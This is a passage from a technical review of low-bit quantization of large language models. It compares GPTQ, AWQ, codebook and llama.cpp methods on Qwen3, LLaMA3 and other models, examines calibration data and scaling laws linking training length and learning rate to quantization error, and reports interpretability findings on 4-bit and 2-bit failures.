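Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on Qwen3, Alibaba's 2025 model family, in *An Empirical Study of Qwen3 Quantization*. Several of them had worked on the LLaMA3 study. They calibrated on 128 samples of C4 and added BoolQ to the usual five tasks, which raises the average accuracy expected from random guessing to 37.5%.

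The averages below are recalculated from the individual task scores because some of the printed averages are wrong. For example, the paper gives an average of 65.6% for the 16-bit Qwen3-1.7B-Base, but the model's six task scores average 63.8%. Using the printed average would make the loss under 4-bit GPTQ appear to be 2.3 points instead of 0.5.

| Base model | 16-bit | GPTQ, 4-bit, groups | AWQ, 3-bit, no groups | AWQ, 3-bit, groups | GPTQ, 2-bit, groups |
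|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 56.5 | 54.8 | 47.5 | 43.9 | 36.5 |
| 1.7B | 63.8 | 63.3 | 54.5 | 46.3 | 38.0 |
| 4B | 68.8 | 67.4 | 55.2 | 47.8 | 37.8 |
| 8B | 71.3 | 71.2 | 60.8 | 51.5 | 40.5 |
| 14B | 73.7 | 72.7 | 64.9 | 54.8 | 43.3 |

At 4 bits, GPTQ kept 91% of the smallest model's above-chance accuracy and at least 96% of every other model's. At 3 bits without groups, AWQ kept 53% of above-chance accuracy on the 0.6B model and 76% on the 14B model. At 2 bits, only the two largest models stayed clearly above chance.

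Zheng and colleagues conclude that Qwen3 degrades more than earlier models at 3 bits or fewer, and suspect that thorough pre-training leaves less redundancy in the weights. Their main evidence is that with 3-bit AWQ in groups of 128, perplexity on C4 rose from 9.2 to 11.6 for LLaMA3-8B and from 10.4 to 23.8 for Qwen3-8B-Base.

The second figure probably comes from a faulty run. Grouping normally improves accuracy, and it raised AWQ's 3-bit average on LLaMA3-8B by 6.6 points, but on Qwen3 it lowered the average for all five base models, by as much as 10 points. AWQ also tries a setting with no scaling, which amounts to round-to-nearest, so AWQ should rarely do much worse than round-to-nearest. Yet the grouped 3-bit AWQ version of the post-trained Qwen3-8B averaged 48.8%, while *First-Order Error Matters* reports 66.0% for round-to-nearest on the same six tasks, with the same group size and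 nearly the same baseline.

When weights were quantized without groups, the comparison reversed, and LLaMA3-8B degraded more than Qwen3-8B-Base. Perplexity on C4 rose from 9.2 to 16.8 for LLaMA3-8B but only from 10.4 to 14.4 for Qwen3-8B-Base. On the five tasks the two studies share, LLaMA3-8B kept 68% of its above-chance accuracy and Qwen3-8B-Base kept 73%. The calibration text may explain part of this difference, since C4 was both the calibration and test text for Qwen3.

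In the paper's results without groups, the commonsense scores for AWQ on the post-trained 8B and 14B models appear to be swapped. As printed, the 4-bit 8B model averages 73.3%, two points above its 16-bit baseline, and the 4-bit 14B model averages only 69.1%.

*When Calibration Data Matter in Sub-4-Bit Language Model Quantization* (Jiang, Chen and Tian, 2026) provides a larger and better test of the claim, comparing several methods on six models from 2023 to 2025. The ten tasks are the usual five plus BoolQ, OpenBookQA, MMLU, LAMBADA and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Guessing would average about 30%. One of the methods, SignRound V2, comes from Intel, where the study was also done. It uses an evenly spaced grid but learns the scales and how to round each weight through 200 rounds of gradient-based updates. The table shows retention with 3-bit weights in groups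 of 128.

| Model | Year | 16-bit average | RTN | GPTQ | AWQ | SignRound V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2023 | 60.8 | 91% | 89% | 92% | 92% |
| Mistral-7B | 2023 | 66.4 | 89% | 88% | 92% | 95% |
| Phi-3-mini | 2024 | 67.2 | 52% | 75% | 90% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2024 | 69.2 | 80% | 84% | 93% | 95% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2025 | 66.2 | 75% | 82% | 90% | 97% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2025 | 55.9 | 45% | 57% | 73% | 89% |

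With round-to-nearest and GPTQ, the newer models of 7 to 8 billion parameters lost more accuracy than the two from 2023. With AWQ the difference nearly disappeared, and with SignRound V2 Qwen3-8B kept the largest share of its accuracy of any model. Newer models therefore seem more sensitive to crude rounding, but a better method can preserve most of their accuracy at 3 bits. Six models from different families are not enough to separate the effect of age from those of size and architecture. The scaling studies in the next section examine these effects more directly.

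### Well-tuned 4-bit models and everyday software

Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, ran more than 500,000 evaluations on the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 models. They quantized the models to 4 bits using GPTQ with groups of 128. The 8B model averaged 79.4% at 4 bits and 80.0% at 16 bits across ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. The 70B model averaged 88.2% and 88.5%, and the 405B model 90.3% and 90.2%. The 4-bit models kept about 99% or more of the 16-bit average at every size.

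These conditions are favourable because Kurtić and colleagues tuned their quantization settings on the group of benchmarks that includes these three tests, although they also checked the settings on a second, harder group. The prompts also contained ten solved examples for HellaSwag and five for WinoGrande, so the tests were not all zero-shot.

The study also compares GPTQ and AWQ at 4 bits. On two sets of academic benchmarks, AWQ led by 0.2 points on the 8B model and 0.4 on the 70B. On open-ended tasks such as chat and programming, GPTQ led by 2.9 and 0.8 points, respectively. Earlier comparisons had favoured AWQ or found a tie. Kurtić and colleagues attribute the difference to their broader tests, better calibration data and a clipping rule that minimises squared error, whereas the AWQ comparison had based the grid on the largest weight. Dan Alistarh, who co-wrote the study, also co-wrote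 GPTQ, so the two methods may not have received equal care. Still, the result shows that their ranking can depend on how well each is tuned.

Quantization settings affected accuracy even at 8 bits. In an earlier study, the 405B model scored 10 points lower with its weights and activations rounded to 8-bit integers than in an 8-bit floating-point version. Kurtić and colleagues reduced the gap to 0.7 points with better settings.

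Many people who run models on their own computers use llama.cpp, a free program with its own weight formats, instead of GPTQ or AWQ. In *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, Kurt (2026) tested 13 of these formats, from nominally 3 to 8 bits, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The newer formats, called K-quants, also quantize the scales to save space, as described in the first section. The bits per weight below are calculated from the file sizes.

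| Format | Bits per weight | HellaSwag | MMLU | GSM8K | WikiText2 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F16 | 16 | 72.5 | 63.5 | 77.6 | 7.32 |
| Q4_K_S | 4.7 | 72.8 | 62.1 | 77.3 | 7.62 |
| Q3_K_L | 4.3 | 73.5 | 62.3 | 74.1 | 7.81 |
| Q3_K_M | 4.0 | 73.4 | 62.0 | 73.2 | 7.96 |
| Q3_K_S | 3.6 | 71.9 | 59.3 | 68.3 | 8.96 |

HellaSwag scores varied little across the 13 formats, from 71.3% to 73.5%, and the lowest came from a 4-bit format. The smallest file, which uses 3-bit weights, kept 99% of above-chance accuracy on HellaSwag but 89% on MMLU, and it lost more than nine points on GSM8K. Testing only on HellaSwag would therefore miss most of the accuracy lost at 3 bits.

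The files are larger than their format names imply because llama.cpp stores some parts of the model, such as the token embeddings, at higher precision. The "3-bit" Q3_K_L file takes up 4.3 bits per weight, close to a 4-bit GPTQ model with groups of 128. Some small score differences are noise, since several 5-bit versions scored higher than the 16-bit model on GSM8K. Kurt did not test llama.cpp's 2-bit formats.

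### Six 2-bit methods on a Polish model

*Bielik-Q2-Sharp* (Prejzner, 2026) compared six of the strongest 2-bit methods on Bielik-11B-v2.3-Instruct, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters. All six used the same calibration text, 512 passages from Polish web pages. Prejzner, an independent researcher with no method of his own in the comparison, spent about $285 on the whole project.

Four of the methods produced working models. VPTQ is also a codebook method, with a second codebook for the errors the first leaves. The scores are averages over ten Polish multiple-choice tasks, with five solved examples in each prompt.

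| Method | Average accuracy | File size (GB) | Bits per weight, from file size |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuIP# | 78.1 | 3.26 | 2.4 |
| QTIP | 79.1 | 3.27 | 2.4 |
| AQLM | 79.4 | 3.62 | 2.6 |
| VPTQ | 79.4 | 5.00 | 3.6 |

QTIP scored one point higher than QuIP# at the same size, which agrees with the method papers. VPTQ scored another 0.3 points higher but used about 50% more bits. Calling all four methods "2-bit" therefore hides their largest difference, which is the number of bits they use.

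The comparison has no 16-bit score for the ten tasks, so it does not support Prejzner's reading of the narrow spread of scores as a sign of a quality ceiling for 2-bit methods on this model. If the original model also scores about 80%, the four methods' scores are close because all of them lost very little accuracy.

A wider test on 22 tasks, including some that require written answers, also includes the 16-bit model for comparison. After the leaderboard corrected for a baseline score on each task, QuIP# reached 61.1% and the 16-bit model 65.7%, so QuIP# kept about 93% of the 16-bit model's score. A 2-bit version made with llama.cpp did as well (61.2%) with a smaller file of about 2.6 GB.

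The two remaining methods, SpinQuant (with GPTQ) and ButterflyQuant, which learns a different kind of rotation, produced incoherent text. SpinQuant needs some rotations while the model runs, and Prejzner found no public software that applied them to this model, so the failure reflects the available software rather than SpinQuant's accuracy. Prejzner warns that models that produce incoherent text can still get reasonable multiple-choice scores, but the evidence for this is weak. The SpinQuant version scored 62.9% on a task where the four working models scored between 85% and 88%, and ButterflyQuant averaged only 41.7% over the multiple-choice tasks.

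### How much the calibration text matters

These studies calibrated on encyclopedia articles, web pages, instruction data and Polish text, which makes their results harder to compare. *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning* (Williams and Aletras, 2024) reports that accuracy on downstream tasks varies substantially with the calibration data. However, its tests also covered pruning, which deletes weights. Jiang and colleagues point out that 4-bit quantization was less sensitive than pruning to the choice of data, and that the average differences between text sources were often small.

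How closely the calibration text matches the test text affects perplexity. In *LLMC* (2024), which benchmarks many methods in one toolkit, LLaMA-2-7B quantized to 3 bits with GPTQ had a WikiText2 perplexity about 0.2 lower when calibrated on WikiText2 than when calibrated on the Pile, a broader text collection. In *Calibrating Beyond English*, Chimoto, Elhoushi and Bassett tested GPTQ and AWQ on ten languages and found significantly lower perplexity with non-English or mixed-language calibration text than with English alone.

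*Evaluating the Generalization Ability of Quantized LLMs* (2024) deliberately calibrates on one data set, or one school subject, and tests on another. It quantizes LLaMA-7B and the Chinese model Baichuan2-7B with four methods at three bit widths. Sensitivity to quantization varied greatly between tasks, and even between data sets for the same task. Natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, was the least sensitive. The accuracy a model loses to quantization on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to its loss on another, even when both test the same skill.

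Jiang and colleagues directly tested whether better calibration text can recover lost accuracy. They compared ordinary text from the Pile with a mixture of 128 Pile documents and 80 documents made from training questions for MMLU, ARC, OpenBookQA and HellaSwag. Each comparison used four random samples per model.

| Method and bits | Models | Pile only | With task questions | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
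| SignRound V2, 2-bit | 6 | 53.7 | 55.5 | 1.8 |
| OmniQuant, 2-bit | 5 | 42.3 | 44.0 | 1.8 |
| AQLM, 2-bit | 6 | 59.1 | 59.8 | 0.7 |
| GPTQ, 3-bit | 6 | 57.5 | 57.7 | 0.2 |
| AWQ, 3-bit | 6 | 60.5 | 60.5 | 0.0 |

At 4 bits, the choice of calibration text changed no method's average by more than 0.1 points. At 2 bits, GPTQ and AWQ lost so much accuracy on these models that the calibration text did not matter. On Llama-3.1-70B, where 2-bit GPTQ stayed somewhat above guessing, calibrating on the task questions raised its average from 36.7% to 39.0%.

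The gains were mostly on tasks in the calibration mixture. On five of the models, 2-bit SignRound V2 gained 3.9 points on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag but only 0.2 on five tasks whose questions the mixture left out. Little of this gain comes from learning the answers, because about 90% of it remained when wrong options were marked as correct. More likely, the calibration questions produce activations similar to those in the tests, so the method reduces the errors that matter on those tests. But Jiang and colleagues found some test questions in the calibration files and have not measured their effect. Scores after such calibration are no longer strictly zero-shot, and comparing them with scores after calibration on ordinary text would be unfair.

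Methods that rely heavily on H, the matrix of input products, may need more carefully chosen calibration text for reasoning models. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) reports that GPTQ does much worse on these models when calibrated on WikiText2 instead of worked reasoning, while FlatQuant's results change little. Kurtić and colleagues found that random tokens were good enough for calibrating the 8B model at 8 bits but lowered accuracy at 4 bits.

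On the usual commonsense tasks, accuracy depends far more on the quantization method than on the calibration text. At 2 bits, Jiang and colleagues found that average accuracy across six models ranged from about 31% with AWQ to 59% with AQLM, while changing the calibration text shifted no method's average by more than two points.

### Retention by bit width and method

The table shows chance-corrected retention from the three studies that cover several bit widths and methods. The LLaMA3 and Qwen3 results use the usual five tasks. The last column averages results on the ten tasks of Jiang and colleagues over six models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The AWQ figures for Qwen3 are for quantization without groups.

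| Bits | Method | LLaMA3-8B | LLaMA3-70B | Qwen3-8B-Base | Six-model average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | RTN | 86% | 98% | – | 95% |
| 4 | GPTQ | 96% | 99% | 100% | 96% |
| 4 | AWQ | 99% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| 4 | SignRound V2 | – | – | – | 99% |
| 3 | RTN | 15% | 32% | – | 73% |
| 3 | GPTQ | 79% | 88% | – | 80% |
| 3 | AWQ | 88% | 95% | 73% | 89% |
| 3 | SignRound V2 | – | – | – | 94% |
| 2 | RTN | 3% | 1% | – | 4% |
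| 2 | GPTQ | 4% | 26% | 11% | 3% |
| 2 | AWQ | 0% | 2% | −1% | 2% |
| 2 | SliM-LLM | 17% | 66% | – | – |
| 2 | DB-LLM | 50% | – | – | – |
| 2 | OmniQuant | – | – | – | 31% |
| 2 | SignRound V2 | – | – | – | 69% |
| 2 | AQLM | – | – | – | 85% |

AQLM's result is the best independent support for using codebooks at 2 bits. AQLM beat SignRound V2 on five of the six models, in a study whose authors had more reason to favour SignRound V2. On the sixth, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, SignRound V2 led by less than a point.

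Most of these studies leave out the strongest 2-bit methods. Huang and colleagues tested QuIP but not QuIP#, which appeared the same year, and the Qwen3 study tested no codebook methods. Jiang and colleagues tested AQLM but not QuIP# or QTIP. Prejzner tested AQLM, QuIP# and QTIP, but on Polish tasks and without a 16-bit score for the multiple-choice comparison. None of the studies includes EfficientQAT or ParetoQ. Readers who want to compare the best codebook and training methods on the usual five tasks, with one model and one full-precision baseline, must therefore still rely on scores from the papers that introduced those methods.

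## Scaling studies: how model size and training move the breaking point

A user with limited memory can choose between a larger model at fewer bits per weight and a smaller one at more bits. Since 2022, better quantization methods have moved the best choice from 4 bits towards 3 and 2. Larger models generally lose less accuracy at a given bit width. Researchers still disagree about whether training on more data makes a model harder to quantize, because the early evidence did not separate the effect of more data from that of the learning rate.

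### Large models at few bits or small models at more

Twelve gigabytes can hold a model with 24 billion weights at 4 bits each or one with 32 billion at 3 bits each. The 3-bit model is the better choice if its extra 8 billion weights add more accuracy than the coarser rounding removes.

Dettmers and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *The case for 4-bit precision*, published the first systematic study of how model size affects the breaking point. They ran more than 35,000 tests on OPT, BLOOM, Pythia and other model families, with 19 million to 176 billion parameters, and averaged accuracy over PIQA, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and LAMBADA. For a fixed total number of bits, accuracy rose as precision dropped from 16 bits per weight to 4, then fell at 3. The only exception was BLOOM-176B, where 3 bits did slightly but not significantly better. The largest OPT and Pythia models scored close to guessing at 3 bits.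 Keeping the 2% of dimensions with the worst outliers at 16 bits stabilised these models, but 4 bits remained the better choice.

Dettmers and Zettlemoyer's answer depended on their methods. They rounded weights without calibration data and expected that methods using such data might do better below 4 bits. Tseng and colleagues reported in 2024 that 3-bit models quantized with QuIP# beat even hypothetical lossless 4-bit models of the same total size. They predicted that 2-bit models would soon overtake 3-bit ones.

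At 2 bits, a larger model is a good use of memory only if the quantization method works on it, and that still depends on the model family. In the QTIP scores given earlier, the 2-bit Llama-2-70B (about 17.5 GB) averaged 6 points higher than the 16-bit Llama-2-7B (14 GB), but the 2-bit Llama-3-70B averaged more than 22 points lower than the 16-bit Llama-3-8B (16 GB).

The training method can determine whether a larger model at 2 bits beats a smaller one at 4 bits. *ParetoQ* reports that its 2-bit MobileLLM-1B scored 1.8 points higher than its 4-bit MobileLLM-600M, despite needing less memory for its weights. With the older LLM-QAT method, the 4-bit 600M model led by 16 points. Across models of 125 million to 3 billion parameters, ParetoQ's three-valued, 2-bit and 3-bit versions offered similar trade-offs between size and accuracy, generally better than at 4 bits. The paper favours 2 bits because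 processors can unpack 2-bit codes more easily than three-valued or 3-bit ones.

### Three models in the same memory

In *1-Bit Wonder*, Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues (2026) trained three models that each fit in about 7.8 GB. The models have 4 billion parameters at 16 bits, 12 billion at 4 bits, and 31 billion at 1 bit. In the two low-bit models, every 64 weights share a scale, which raises storage to 4.25 and 1.25 bits per weight. At those rates, their weights would need 6.4 GB and 4.8 GB, but their embeddings and output layers stay at 16 bits, which accounts for the rest. The team rounded both models' weights from almost the start of training, using unevenly spaced values found by clustering the weights.

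| | 4B, 16-bit | 12B, 4-bit | 31B, 1-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 50.2 | 55.4 | 54.7 |
| PIQA | 75.0 | 76.9 | 77.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 41.2 | 49.2 | 50.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 71.3 | 75.3 | 77.3 |
| Average of these four | 59.4 | 64.2 | 65.0 |
| MMLU | 33.2 | 50.9 | 51.6 |
| GSM8K | 27.9 | 48.5 | 45.3 |
| Tokens per second, one user | 88.8 | 79.3 | 60.7 |

Going from 16 bits to 4 and tripling the number of weights added almost 5 points on the commonsense tasks. Going from 4 bits to 1 added less than one point, lowered the GSM8K score and made the model slower. Maskey and colleagues describe this pattern with an effective number of parameters:

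N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))

Here N is the actual number of parameters, P the number of bits per weight and γ a fitted constant, 3.32 for their grid. The formula gives about 4.0 billion effective parameters for the 16-bit model, 8.7 billion for the 4-bit model and 9.7 billion for the 1-bit model, so most of the predicted gain also comes from going from 16 to 4 bits.

Maskey and colleagues conclude from the formula that the lowest workable precision is best for a fixed amount of memory. However, the formula leads to that conclusion for any γ, because (1 − e^(−P/γ)) / P always falls as P rises. The trained models are therefore better evidence than the fit, and they show only a small advantage for 1 bit over 4 bits.

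The comparison also holds memory fixed but not training computation. If all three models trained on the same 150 billion tokens, as their matching recipes imply, the 31B model needed nearly eight times as much computation as the 4B model. A developer could have used that computation to train the 4B model on far more text.

The best bit width may also depend on what users need besides accuracy. Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models*, tested Llama 3 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters with six quantization methods. Accuracy on TriviaQA's factual questions kept rising with the total number of bits, but the uncertainty of moderately sized models at 4 bits best indicated which answers were wrong.

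### Two laws for the effect of training data

Two studies from November 2024 concluded that a model becomes harder to quantize as it trains on more data. Both measured how much quantization increased the loss per token.

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained models with 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens and quantized them with GPTQ. They fitted the added loss δ with

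δ = C × (D^0.507 / N^0.344) × e^(−P/0.591)

where D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters outside the embeddings, P the number of bits per weight after quantization, and C a constant. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model trained on more data packs more information into its weights, so that disturbing them does more harm. They found the same trend with AWQ and round-to-nearest.

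A common rule of thumb for using training compute efficiently is 20 tokens per parameter. Llama-3-8B was trained on about 2,000, or 100 times as many. Under the formula, 100 times as much data at a fixed model size multiplies the loss added by quantization by 100^0.507, or about 10. If 4-bit quantization added 0.02 to the per-token loss of a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, it would add about 0.21 after training on 2,000. Undoing this increase would take 1.4 more bits per weight. This prediction is an extrapolation, since the experiments went up to only about 1,000 tokens per parameter.

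The law also implies that beyond a certain amount of training, more training makes the quantized model worse, because the loss added by rounding grows faster than the original model's loss falls. With the fitted constants, each bit removed divides that amount of training by about 5.4.

Ouyang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, used larger models that already existed. The developers of Pythia had saved copies, called checkpoints, throughout training. Ouyang and colleagues quantized 20 checkpoints of each of six models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and up to 206 billion training tokens, to 2, 3 and 4 bits with GPTQ. They obtained

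δ = 0.017 × D^0.525 / (N^0.226 × P^5.50)

with the same symbols. The two laws give similar answers despite their different forms:

| Change | Added loss, Kumar and colleagues | Added loss, Ouyang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much training data | × 3.2 | × 3.4 |
| Ten times as many parameters | × 0.45 | × 0.59 |
| Ten times as much of both | × 1.5 | × 2.0 |
| 4 bits to 3 | × 5.4 | × 4.9 |

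In both laws, quantization adds less loss to a larger model if the training data stays the same, but slightly more if the data grows in proportion to model size. In the law of Ouyang and colleagues, going from 3 bits to 2 multiplies the added loss by 9.3. This is more than twice the fourfold increase that rate-distortion theory gives for squared error, and it is consistent with the sudden collapse of GPTQ models at 2 bits.

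The most widely noticed result was a forecast for models trained on 100 trillion tokens. Under the published formula, quantizing to 4 bits would raise a 7-billion-parameter model's loss by 1.1 per token, tripling its perplexity, and a 405-billion-parameter model's loss by 0.44 per token.

Such extrapolations can be checked against existing models. For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, roughly matching LLaMA3-8B, the formula gives an added loss of 0.40 at 4 bits and 1.9 at 3 bits. The perplexities that Huang and colleagues measured for 4-bit GPTQ correspond to an added loss of only 0.06. At 3 bits, the AWQ results quoted in the Qwen3 study correspond to 0.23 with group-wise quantization and 0.60 without it. Smaller groups and better methods may explain part of the difference. The constants fitted to Pythia clearly overstate the damage for LLaMA3-8B, but the form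 of the law may hold more widely, since Ouyang and colleagues also fitted new constants for Llama and Qwen models.

### The learning rate as a confound

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training, which lets the weights settle and reduces the model's loss. In a cosine schedule, the rate declines gradually over the whole run. In a warmup-stable-decay schedule, it rises briefly, stays constant for most of the run and then drops quickly.

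Pythia's later checkpoints had seen more data and also had a lower learning rate, and either could have made them harder to quantize. Ouyang and colleagues explain the trend by noting that weights move less between late checkpoints, so rounding pushes them outside their recent range. But a falling learning rate would also make the weights move less.

Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, separated the effect of training length from that of learning-rate decay. They applied GPTQ at 3 and 4 bits to hundreds of checkpoints from open training runs, covering models of up to 32 billion parameters trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. The clearest result came from SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model. Its quantization error rose early in training, then stayed nearly flat through about 10 trillion tokens at a constant learning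 rate. When the learning rate fell, the error rose sharply. OpenSci-1.3B, trained on 1 trillion tokens, behaved similarly.

The results for OLMo2 and Apertus were less clear. In the 1 to 32 billion parameter OLMo2 models, error rose slowly while the learning rate followed a cosine schedule, then sharply when the rate dropped faster. That final phase also used different, higher-quality data, which could have contributed to the sharp rise. Apertus-8B, the model trained on 15 trillion tokens, had large and erratic errors from the beginning, but they also grew as the learning rate fell.

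Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues then trained a 160-million-parameter model themselves, using the same kind of text throughout. They kept the learning rate constant in the main run and, at several points between 12 and 100 billion tokens, started a separate branch in which they lowered it. The finished models had similar quantization errors regardless of how much training they had received. Under the law of Kumar and colleagues, the error would have almost tripled over this range, since (100/12)^0.507 is about 2.9.

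They also repeated the experiment of Kumar and colleagues with models of 70 and 160 million parameters. With the original cosine schedule, the loss added by quantization again grew with the amount of training data. With a warmup-stable-decay schedule, it grew more slowly for the smaller model and not at all for the larger one, and the 16-bit models could also reach a lower loss. Since the added loss still grew for the 70-million-parameter model, the amount of data may have some effect, at least in very small models.

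Kumar and colleagues had also tested a linear decline in the learning rate after warmup on their 30-million-parameter model, and the effect of data remained. This does not rule out the learning rate as a cause. A linear schedule, like a cosine one, spreads the decline over the whole run, so a longer run spends more steps at low learning rates.

### Sharper minima and averaged weights

The shape of the loss around the final weights offers a possible mechanism. If rounding shifts each weight by an independent error with mean zero and variance s², the average increase in loss is approximately

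ΔL ≈ ½ × s² × Σ κ_i

where κ_i is the curvature of the loss along weight i, a measure of how steeply the loss rises as that weight moves away from its best value. The same rounding error therefore does more harm where the loss has a sharp minimum.

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues estimated the summed curvature for their 160-million-parameter model. It stayed stable while the learning rate was constant and rose abruptly when the rate fell, much as the quantization error did. Models trained with a higher peak learning rate ended in flatter regions, and rounding increased their loss less even though it moved their weights further.

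A higher learning rate does not necessarily reduce accuracy at 16 bits. Models trained with peak rates of 0.001 and 0.003 reached similar losses before quantization, but the one trained at 0.003 did better afterwards. The pattern also held for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo2 model trained on 300 billion tokens. The final learning rate does not fully explain quantization error, though. In one comparison, a cosine schedule with a high peak gave a lower error than a warmup-stable-decay schedule.

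Averaging checkpoints is another way to finish training, and it leaves the model less sensitive to rounding than lowering the learning rate does. Checkpoints saved at a constant learning rate scatter around a good solution, and averaging them cancels some of the scatter. Lowering the learning rate also reduces the scatter, but it moves the model into a sharper region, where small changes to the weights raise the loss more. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model at a constant rate and averaged its latest five checkpoints, saved 500 steps apart. At 16 bits, the averaged model had a higher loss than models finished with a lower learning rate, but at 3 bits its loss was lower than all of theirs.

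Averaging also helped in released models. The final OLMo2 models with 7 billion or more parameters are averages of several models trained on different data mixtures, and each average had a lower quantization error than any of its components. For OLMo-1B, averaging saved checkpoints gave a better model than the final checkpoint both before and after quantization.

### Accuracy at 3 bits

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also tested SmolLM3 on 12 benchmarks, including the usual five, with five solved examples in each prompt. At 3 bits, the drop in accuracy fluctuated more than the validation loss but followed a similar pattern, growing as the learning rate fell.

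Their measure of the damage makes this result harder to interpret. It divides the drop in accuracy by the original model's error rate:

relative drop = (A − Â) / (1 − A)

where A is the accuracy at 16 bits and Â the accuracy at 3 bits. Suppose that quantization lowers accuracy from 60% to 55% before the learning rate falls and from 70% to 65% afterwards. The relative drop rises from 12.5% to 16.7%, although the model loses 5 points in both cases. If guessing gives 35%, chance-corrected retention improves from 80% to 86%. Since the original model improves as its learning rate falls, part of the apparent increase in damage may come from the measure. The increase in validation loss is therefore stronger evidence.

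Later training also changed how much accuracy SmolLM3 lost when quantized. Extending its context, the amount of text it can process at once, made the model easier to quantize. Further training on general reasoning made it much harder to quantize, and instruction and preference training then partly reversed this. The released model, a weighted average of two checkpoints, lost less accuracy than either. A scaling law based only on model size, training tokens and bit width cannot predict these changes.

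### Size, data and what would settle the dispute

Larger models have a well-supported advantage at a given bit width. Both scaling laws include it, and the independent comparisons show it within model families. The failures of Llama-3-70B at 2 bits and of the largest OPT models at 3 bits are exceptions.

The effect of data volume is not settled. Finished models are more sensitive to rounding than the same models earlier in training, but the controlled experiments suggest that much of this comes from how training ends. Those experiments were small, with models of 70 and 160 million parameters and at most 100 billion training tokens. SmolLM3's error stayed flat over trillions of tokens, which supports this explanation, but it was measured before training finished. A direct test would lower the learning rate in separate copies of one large run, after 1 trillion and after 10 trillion tokens,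 use the same data in both final phases, and compare the quantized models.

Until then, Qwen3's apparent fragility at 3 bits is weak evidence that long training leaves less room for quantization, because the Qwen3 models differ from older ones in their learning rates and later training stages as well as their data. Maskey and colleagues (2026) do not resolve the question either. They trained models with rounded weights instead of quantizing finished ones, and they list the learning-rate schedule among the choices that could change their conclusions.

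## Studies of model internals: what fails at 4 bits and at 2 bits

Benchmarks and scaling laws show how much accuracy a quantized model loses, but not what goes wrong inside it. Comparisons of internal activations suggest that ordinary 4-bit rounding weakens a model's computations but leaves them working, while 2-bit GPTQ and AWQ break them. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) calls the first failure signal degradation and the second computation collapse. This distinction holds for the methods tested, but the accuracy of 2-bit codebook models suggests that quantizing to 2 bits need not cause a collapse.

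### Following a fact through the layers

Llama-3.1-8B passes each token through 32 layers, each a whole transformer block with attention and feed-forward parts. Each layer adds its output to a running vector for that token, called the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix turns this vector into probabilities for the next token.

Zhou and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on prompts such as "The capital of [X] is", covering 39 kinds of fact. At full precision, the model answered 7,777 prompts correctly. After they quantized it to 4 bits using GPTQ with groups of 128 weights, it got 2,116 of these wrong, or 27%. When they repeated the main tests on Qwen3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, those models lost about 12%. Commonsense tests usually show smaller losses at 4 bits, probably because ranking a few given options is easier than producing the exact word.

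Zhou and colleagues tracked the probability of the correct answer across layers with the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream after every layer. In the 4-bit model, the correct answer gained probability in the middle and late layers even on prompts the model failed, though less than at full precision. It typically ended up among the five most likely tokens. In the 2-bit model, its probability stayed near zero at every layer, and the model produced common words such as "the".

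Activation patching tests whether the later layers still work. Zhou and colleagues copied the residual stream at one layer and one token from the full-precision model into the quantized model, then ran the remaining quantized layers. In the 4-bit model, patching in an early-layer state at the last token of the subject (such as a country's name) made the right answer much more likely. The same patch had no effect in the 2-bit model, so its later layers could not use even a full-precision input.

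A third test measured how far the probability of the right answer fell when single states were set to zero. The 4-bit model depended on the same tokens and layers as the original. The 2-bit model showed no clear pattern, which the paper interprets as a breakdown. But a probability already near zero can hardly fall, so this result adds little evidence.

### Repairing a 4-bit model

If 4-bit rounding only weakens the answer, a small correction should bring it back. Zhou and colleagues tried a repair in two steps, without any training:

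1. Protect the most sensitive weights. In Llama and Mistral, they kept the first two layers at 8 bits, for an average of 4.25 bits per weight. In Qwen3 and Gemma, where the damage was more even, they protected weights with many outliers, for an average of 4.1 bits.
2. Find the layer whose prediction is most confident and amplify that prediction by a factor of 2 to 9, depending on the model.

The table shows the share of failed prompts that each model then answered correctly.

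| Model | Protection only | Protection and amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.9% | 75.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 66.9% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.2% | 79.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 33.9% | 64.1% |

Recovering 64% to 81% of the failed prompts is strong evidence that the facts were still in the weights. These figures overstate the repair's effect, though, because many failed prompts were near misses that a different rounding would get right. On Llama-3.1-8B, without any repair, 4-bit AWQ correctly answered 28% of the prompts that GPTQ had failed, and 3-bit AWQ answered 18%. The results also cover only failed prompts, so they do not show whether amplification made any correct answers wrong.

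### Broken layers at 2 bits

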